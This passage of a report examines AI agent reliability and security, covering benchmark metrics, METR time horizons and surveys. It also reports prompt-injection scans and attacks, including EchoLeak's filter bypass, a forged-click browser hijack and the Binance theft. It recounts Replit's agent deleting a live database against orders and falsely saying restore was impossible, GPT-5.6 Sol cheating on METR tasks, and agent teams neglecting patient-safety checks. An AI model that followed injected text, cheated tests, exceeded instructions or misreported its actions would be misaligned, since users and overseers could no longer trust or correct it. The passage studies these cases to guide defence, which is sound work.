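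Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains that the final version of the paper corrects an error in the consistency calculation. The original formula compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate. But its estimate of the variation was 25% too high for five runs, so every task with mixed results got a score below zero, which the program raised to zero. A task completed in four runs out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or in copies online.

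The corrected score is still slightly too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

### What improved and what lagged

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The next table compares three models on τ-bench, using Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

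| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Consistency improved much less than accuracy. An agent would get GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 if its results split four to one on seven of the 26 tasks and never varied on the other 19. Claude 3 Haiku came close to that score largely by failing the same tasks every time. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 71.5% accuracy and one with 34.7% both had an outcome consistency of 0.70. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more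 between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. The cost of a run was hard to predict, especially on GAIA.

Newer models broke the airline's rules far less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o, a much older model, judged the violations. But the rise in compliance from 36% to around 95% is too large to dismiss as judging error.

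Most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, reducing GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ-bench from about 60% to 53%, though they did not reduce GPT-5.5's. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score means little because it could complete only about five of the 26 tasks. On GAIA, rephrasing caused pronounced drops for several models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads an open-ended question can start a completely different search, while an agent using an airline's software has fewer ways to go wrong.

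On τ-bench, these models may have become better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose toward the high confidence they already reported. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would have calibration scores of 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 at the accuracies in the table, close to the measured scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. On GAIA, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently reported less confidence than its results justified.

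On τ-bench, models' confidence became better at separating correct results from incorrect ones (discrimination), but for most models it still gave almost no indication of which results to trust. On GAIA, discrimination stopped improving, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

### Shorter tasks for higher reliability

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run each agent six times on every task, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

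Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
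| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

A user who wants success four times out of five instead of half the time therefore has to choose tasks four to ten times shorter. The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind both figures. For a success rate p, the horizon is

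h(1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the curve for Claude Mythos Preview held that far, its 99% horizon would be only about three minutes. That is an extrapolation well beyond the evidence, but it shows how quickly the permissible task shrinks when a user can't tolerate failure.

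An agent can consistently succeed on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A hospital could learn to avoid the tasks on which an agent always fails, but it would still need to check the agent's work on those with mixed results.

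Some newer models have no usable 50% time horizon. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks, and the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Much of a hospital's correspondence also needs judgement, so horizons from software tasks may overstate how well an agent would handle it.

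### Teams of agents that check less

An obvious way to catch mistakes is to have several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

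One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500, the average would be $1,445.

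The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five or less for the two weaker models. The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles, weighing misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on a different job.

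Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people doing less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read each run's records and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Team members tended to finish their own part and leave the whole program to someone else. After the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap across the models fell from 24 points to 4.

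This is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model that read the records had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its notes, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The teams were also making a trade-off, since the programs that missed more patients cost less to run.

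Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably closed the gap. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. If the hospital gave reading, booking and replying to three different agents, it would similarly need one that checks whether the patient got the right appointment.

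### Whether better models will solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work even as models become more capable. They accept that a model which always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect, and that developers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the predictable and erratic assistants do.

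Their own data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents in the dashboard's overall table, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable (the correlation is about 0.92), though an extra 10 points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability. The slope is so shallow partly because robustness scores were already close to their maximum.

METR found a similar pattern. The 80% horizon was 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 3.1 hours for the version of Mythos Preview that followed in April 2026. Newer models fail less often on tasks of a given length. But METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking. Waiting for better models is sensible if the hospital only ever wants its mail sorted, but it may see about as many failures as before if it gives the assistant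 longer jobs each time the models improve.

The Princeton trend also omits the newest models, since in late November 2026 the dashboard still had no models released after May. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, but still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Neither evaluation measures consistency as Princeton defines it, but both show that the most capable models are still some way from the perfect accuracy at which the objection becomes certain.

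The reliability an AI system needs depends on who acts on its output. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could save hours by drafting replies for a clerk to check, but it would be dangerous if it sent the replies itself.

### What the measurements leave out

The Princeton team used two benchmarks, which cover very little of the work people give to agents, and ran only one agent program on each. Tests that last minutes can't show how errors build up over days, and failures in live services can involve staff, customers and software that no benchmark includes. As with tests of attacks, a result holds only for the configuration tested, so Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes.

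Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attack from their study, which is its largest omission. The team argues in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* that agents behave inconsistently "even without adversaries". The failures in their fault test were random, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one. Consistency can even help the attacker, because a hidden instruction that hijacks a perfectly consistent assistant once will hijack it every time.

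## Attacks observed in the field and surveys of organisations

Laboratory tests and competitions measure how often attacks work, but the hospital also needs to know how many people are trying them. Most of the evidence on this comes from searching public web pages for indirect prompt injections, because outsiders can read those pages but can't search a company's email.

### Google's search of the public web

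In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot holds two to three billion pages, mostly static, such as blogs and forums. The archive contains little social media because its crawler skips pages that require a login or disallow crawling.

Google first used a program to search the pages for familiar phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each text and assess whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

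Most of the remaining injections were pranks, advertising or attempts to control how AI systems used a site. According to SecurityWeek, one was an instruction for visiting assistants to tweet like a bird. Others were instructions to add context to summaries, promote a business over its rivals or leave the site. One was meant to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were attempts to steal data, for example by having passwords sent to an email address, and several were instructions to delete the user's files. Google thought most of these came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

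Malicious cases rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if there were only 25 cases to begin with, but not if there were 25,000. The count could also rise without any new attackers, because one website owner can paste the same text into hundreds of pages.

### How rare the injections are

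Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report the missing total of pages searched, so the rate of injection can be estimated. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the 27,860 matches, they accepted 12,075 as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000. These rates are hard to reconcile with the claim in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

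The team found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The next table sorts the combined set by purpose, though some injections had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots posing as people | 3,096 | 245 |
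| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to obtain data. Another 157 were meant to run harmful commands, such as deleting a database. In the Common Crawl part of the data, the site's own operator wrote 81% of the injections. Many of these operators were apparently trying to keep AI systems from copying their pages, so counting every injection as a criminal attack would be misleading.

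Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. A filter could easily block those templates. But some of this repetition may come from the search method, since searching for familiar phrases mostly finds injections that contain them.

Of the pages that the team could find in an archive from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection. This doesn't show that injections have become more common, because the team selected pages that had one in October 2025 and so missed any page whose owner had removed one by then.

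To see whether the injections worked, the team picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed injections most often, in 8% of runs, probably because plain text loses the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden. Commercial models with secret parameters followed them in five of 800 runs.

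These rates may make the models look safer than they are. About a quarter of the runs on the rawest format ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model, and in those runs the model couldn't follow the injection. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models also had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would have done next.

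### What a search for known phrases misses

An attacker can evade a phrase search by changing how the text is written or loaded. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an advertisement for military glasses that Unit 42 considers a scam. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker tried 24 versions of this text. Some replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, some used other languages, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. A search of the stored page for English phrases would miss many of these versions.

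Khodayari and colleagues add that their method can't find instructions inside images. It would also miss a site that shows an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. They call their count a lower bound, and Google's count is also a lower bound.

Neither search covered email, internal documents or pages behind a login. This is the most important gap for the hospital, whose assistant mainly reads email. Someone who wants one hospital's records has no reason to put the attack on a public website where researchers might find it.

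Finding an injection also doesn't show that it worked. Unit 42 calls the advertisement the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden instruction to delete an AI system's database counts as critical even if no system with a database ever reads it.

### Later reports from security companies

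By the summer of 2026, researchers were finding pages built to take money from agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as software documentation. Hidden text told agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave them ways to pay. The person behind the site had ten code repositories linked to similar sites. A second campaign used a fake copy of the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, which contained instructions for AI systems to rank the copy above the real site.

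Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment, where four of the models paid. In the DeBank test, no model trusted the fake site when it could also see the real one, but one was fooled when the fake appeared among other sources and another when it appeared alone. These attacks were better designed than most of what Google found. Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they measured only what happened in its own test environment.

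No one has shown that an agent outside the test paid. SC Media reported that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the small amount requested on the site. Victims could also have paid by card, which the wallet wouldn't show, and human visitors were asked for the same payment. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". A count based on that database would therefore include a loss that Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish.

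Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, describes the sharpest increase. Check Point sells security software and monitors the prompts that pass through its products. It reported that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level.

Check Point used prompt length as a stand-in for indirect injection, on the grounds that an agent's prompts grow long when they include web pages and documents. This is reasonable, but the measure would include long jailbreaks that users paste in. The rate also depends on how often the detector is wrong. If it flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would account for half of a 1% rate. Longer texts give a detector more chances to make a mistake. Check Point doesn't say in its summary how many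 prompts or customers the figure covers, or whether the detector changed between March and May.

Check Point Research also says that indirect injection has moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use", and cites Khodayari and colleagues' 15,300 injections in support. It mentions that the motives vary and that marketers and publishers wrote some of the injections, but leaves out the finding that only 13 aimed to steal data. This omission makes routine criminal use seem better established than it is.

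Other companies have reported on the supply of attack tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals have begun advertising injection tools by subscription on closed forums. Proofpoint calls the tools "still experimental". The security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools and tens of thousands of suspicious ones in public repositories in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Advertisements and tools in repositories don't by themselves show that anyone was attacked.

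Zscaler, Check Point, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and ESET all sell protection against the threats they describe. Zscaler's post ends with a notice about its own products, and Unit 42 lists Palo Alto Networks' products near the top of its post. This doesn't make their findings false, and other researchers can check the addresses Zscaler published for the sites it found. But a security vendor has more reason to report on an alarming month than a quiet one, and readers who see only the alarming months can't work out the trend. Google's incentives are more mixed, because it sells both security services and the AI systems under attack.

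### Why so few serious attacks have come to light

Adaptive attacks beat most defences in the laboratory, yet searches of the web find mostly pranks. These results are compatible because the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people attempt them.

Criminals may find it easier to steal the hospital's passwords through the software around its AI assistant than to manipulate the assistant itself. Check Point says that ordinary weaknesses in the software around AI models are among the most actively exploited. A flaw in Ollama, a program for running models, exposed prompts and passwords on roughly 300,000 servers to anyone who sent a few requests. Check Point's researchers also reviewed 10,000 servers that connect agents to outside tools and found security weaknesses in 40% of them.

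Google offers a second explanation, that agents weren't worth attacking because, until recently, even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Four of 26 models paid $3 on Zscaler's payment site, so if agents used those models equally often, the site would earn roughly 46 cents per visit from agents with a payment tool and no spending limit. If only one visiting agent in 100 could pay without asking anyone, the site would earn less than half a cent per visit. These earnings are small, but they would grow quickly if companies let more agents spend money. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated for this reason.

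The third possibility is that serious attacks are happening unnoticed. In Gray Swan's competition, most of the successful attacks had to leave no trace in the agent's reply, and participants managed this thousands of times. A hospital might never connect a leaked record with an email its AI assistant read weeks earlier. Unit 42 admits that defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed.

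The first explanation has the best evidence, because Check Point and others can point to the exposed servers. If the second is right, attacks should increase as agents gain more access. Google's 32% and Check Point's fivefold rise both fit that prediction, but neither figure is strong enough to confirm it. The third is almost impossible to disprove, and it is more plausible for stolen data than for stolen money, since a missing payment usually shows up on somebody's statement. None of the three suggests that agents have become safe. If the first two are right, the hospital has so far been protected mainly by criminals' lack of interest, and they could become interested long before its software improves.

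### What organisations say about their readiness

Surveys measure whether organisations have prepared for attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Only three had the right tools to secure their systems, a figure that US government advisers quoted a year later. The interviews predate ChatGPT and today's agents, so they are useful mainly as history.

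The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a much larger survey. According to AB magazine, it had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including senior executives, academics and people from civil society and the public sector. The World Economic Forum reports that 64% said their organisation had a process for checking that AI tools are secure before it starts using them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition.

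The 64% consists of 40% who said they review their AI tools periodically and 24% who said they assess them only once. A single assessment soon goes out of date when a vendor changes the model every few months. In the same survey, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. Many organisations therefore recognise the risk but don't regularly check their own tools.

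The 804 respondents weren't a random sample of the world's organisations, so the margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of that size doesn't apply. The World Economic Forum thanks bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to the survey, and people who answer a survey on cybersecurity probably care about it more than average. The true share of organisations that assess their AI tools is therefore likely to be lower than 64%. A change in who answered could also explain some of the rise from 37%, though it would take a large change to explain all of it.

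A "no" is more informative than a "yes", because few people have a reason to invent a failing. "Yes" could mean anything from a month of adaptive attacks to a form the vendor fills in. The hospital could truthfully answer yes after running a fixed list of attacks that its assistant was bound to withstand. The person answering may also not know about every tool in use. Check Point found that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without official approval, and a company can't assess a tool it doesn't know about. The question also doesn't cover what happens after deployment, such as whether the hospital could cut off a hijacked assistant's access or keep working without it.

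Check Point's researchers scanned about 46,500 published software packages for a settings file that the coding agent Claude Code creates, which can contain a developer's passwords. They found the file in 428 packages. About 33 of those (one in 13, or 0.07% of all packages scanned) contained passwords or keys that still worked. The scan covers only one mistake with one product, but unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own security.

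### What agent developers disclose

A buyer can't assess an agent properly if its developer publishes nothing about how it was tested. The AI Agent Index, an academic project, records what developers publish about their agents. Its 2025 edition covered 30 prominent agents and concluded that most developers share little information about safety or evaluations.

A developer that publishes no test results may still have tested its system. Some companies keep their results private, perhaps because a published failure rate would help attackers or put off customers. Anthropic has published the rates at which attackers hijacked its models, so journalists can write about them, while a competitor may look safer simply because it publishes nothing. A hospital considering an agent faces much the same problem whether the agent is untested or its results are secret, and it can ask for the results before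 signing a contract.

### Whether "most" AI in use is fragile

None of these scans or surveys measures what share of deployed AI systems is fragile. The scans count injections on web pages, whether or not any AI system reads them. The surveys count organisations, each of which may run one AI system or hundreds. Zscaler tested 26 individual models, and 22 didn't pay the scammer, but nobody had adapted the attack to them.

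The closest support for "most" comes from figures on preparation. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 edition, 63% of respondents said that their organisation had no process for assessing AI tools before deployment. A year later the figure was 36%, although the sample is biased and the true share could still be a majority. The strongest evidence of vulnerability to attack is that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they examined. Those systems were leading language models attacked by specialists, but the AI in use also includes fraud detectors, spam filters and programs that read medical scans.

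To justify calling AI systems fragile, researchers would need a list of the systems in use, a random sample from it, and permission to attack each one with the same time, skill and access. The result would depend heavily on the attacker they chose, because most systems might fail against a specialist with a week to work but withstand a stranger who sends one email.

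## Incidents in deployed systems

Detailed accounts of incidents can show how a failure spreads through an organisation and what finally stops it, whereas scans and surveys only count attacks and precautions. Five accounts from 2025 and 2026 cover a huge theft, two flaws that researchers found in AI assistants, and two failures that involved no attacker. NIST's four goals for a resilient system (anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt) help separate what failed in each case from what worked.

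### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied the accusation.

Binance published its findings on 3 November. The table draws on two accounts of them, AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026). A and C worked on the wallets, which hold the exchange's coins.

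| Date | What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software | Unchecked download |
| September | A fake recruiter gave engineer B a coding exercise that contained malware | Outside code run on a work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and engineer C | Access through the AI tool |
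| 20 October | On A's computer they found a deployment token, a credential for starting programs on Binance's servers | Powerful credential within reach of a laptop |
| 29 October | They logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials and started a program that launched the theft | Permissions that reached the wallets |

The attackers reached the service that signs Binance's transactions and had it approve their own transfers, apparently without ever stealing the wallets' private keys. Starting at 20:05 UTC, five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. The attackers then took other coins.

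Binance received an internal alert about the large transfers and suspended withdrawals, but the thefts continued. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers had used an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program, so they could move coins without going through the withdrawal system. Binance had no procedure for cancelling these delegations and had to create one during the attack. It had also split the power to sign transactions, which makes a key harder to steal but slowed the response because no single key could cancel the delegations at once. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

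### What the AI tool contributed

The AI tool's role is the least clear part of the incident. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) describes it as a way to reach the deployment token. The attackers may have tricked the model with carefully written text, or they may have given it orders from B's computer. In the second case, the model could have worked as intended, because it couldn't distinguish their orders from the engineer's.

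Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that the tool could reach more than B's job required, although the company might have rebuilt them after a theft this large anyway. If the attackers only gave orders from B's computer, the theft is evidence of poor containment, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

Engineer A downloaded the tampered copy of Homebrew while setting up an AI coding assistant, but the malware came from an advertisement that an engineer installing any other program could have clicked on. The theft also required B's interview and A's token. Some press coverage gave AI a larger role than this. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed the practice of having AI write software from plain descriptions.

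Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new thing about the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps in the attack were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model". Segal also called this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI.

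The published sequence supports Segal. The attackers may still have used AI to write the malware or prepare the interviews, even though neither step requires it. The laundering afterwards looked automated too. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent.

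Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the theft would have failed without the AI tool. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and had nine days between finding the token and using it, so they might have reached the wallet engineers some other way.

### What Binance recovered

Binance noticed the June download, replaced A's computer and changed the credentials. But the attackers had already learned what A and the other wallet engineers did, and four months later they targeted A again through a colleague. Well before the money disappeared, Binance had failed to adapt to the fact that its wallet team was now a known target.

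Binance also failed to withstand the attack, since it could neither stop the transfers nor keep its normal service running. Recovery went much better for customers. On 31 October, Binance (2026) said it had replaced 90% of the stolen assets, using an emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund and its own treasury. A few days later it had replaced 98%, according to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026), and the rest were little-traded coins that are harder to buy.

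Greig reported that deposits and withdrawals reopened on 1 November. Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026) dated the end of a withdrawal freeze to 27 November, so the first reopening was presumably partial. "Recovery complete" refers to customers' balances, not the stolen money. About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen or intercepted. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that, as of 22 November, another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack and Binance hadn't confirmed how much it had got back.

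Few organisations could recover this way. Binance had billions of dollars in reserve, and lost bitcoin can be replaced with other bitcoin. If the hospital's assistant leaked patients' records, no amount of money could make them private again, so the hospital has to rely much more on preventing and limiting the damage.

Binance has replaced the affected devices, retired the stolen credentials and hired outside experts to review its findings, which are still preliminary. How well it has adapted will depend partly on whether it now limits what one engineer's computer can access.

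### EchoLeak and the forged click

Researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An outsider needed only to send an email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click on anything.

The email sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put some of the confidential text into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the confidential text, to the attacker.

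Microsoft had defenses against much of this attack, but the researchers got around them. One filter looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as if they were meant for the human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. The page loaded images only from approved addresses, but some of these belonged to Microsoft services that could pass the request on to an outsider.

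The researchers adapted their attack to each of these three barriers in turn. Extra barriers make more work for an attacker who does this, but they don't multiply the protection as they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, three barriers that each stopped 99% of attacks would together let through only one in a million.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published the details in June 2025. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, which is plausible because it runs the service and could look for traces of the attack, but outsiders can't check. The fix took about four months, and a criminal who had found the same flaw could have used it during that time. Microsoft could completely close the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved addresses,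 because those are ordinary software, but David C doubts that anyone can remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

A flaw in a browser assistant looks similar but has a different cause. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's web browsing assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the assistant waits for the user to click before starting one of nine built-in tasks. But it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one.

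Constantin groups this with three other attacks that researchers published within about ten days, including one that poisoned an agent's memory, and argues that they all share one flaw. They all show that an assistant becomes more dangerous as it gains access to email and other accounts. But the forged click worked because the software around the model accepted a fake command as real, which developers can prevent by checking where a click came from. EchoLeak depended instead on the model confusing data with instructions. A company that treats the two as the same flaw could retrain its model when it needs to fix a few lines of code.

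The attacker also needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than sending an email. Some extensions already have permission to read every page a user opens, so the flaw is most useful to those that don't. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity in the assistant's default mode and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because the assistant could then read the data silently.

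These two cases are weaker evidence about resilience than the Binance theft. They show how the products failed to withstand attacks by researchers and, for EchoLeak, how the vendor adapted. They can't show how well a company would have noticed a real theft of its data or kept working afterwards, because no such theft is known in either case.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. Although nobody had attacked the agent and Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

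The agent was able to violate its instructions because it still had write access to the database. Replit had not separated the development database, where mistakes do little harm, from the one the finished application relied on. Engineers have kept the two apart for decades because human programmers also sometimes run the wrong command. This was therefore an ordinary failure of anticipation, although an agent that works quickly and unsupervised gives it more chances to happen.

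When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after seeing empty results, and many headlines repeated this. The reply is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model's explanation is itself predicted text, and the model may have no reliable record of what caused its earlier action. The log of commands is good evidence of the deletion itself.

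The agent then wrote that restoring the database was impossible, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. Recovery was possible because Replit kept earlier versions of the data that the agent hadn't destroyed, and because Lemkin checked the agent's claim. Someone who trusted it might have given up, or started re-entering the records by hand and made the backup harder to use.

If the hospital's assistant corrupts the appointment list, staff shouldn't rely on the assistant to find out what it did or whether the damage can be reversed. They need logs and backups that the assistant can't alter, and someone who has practised using them.

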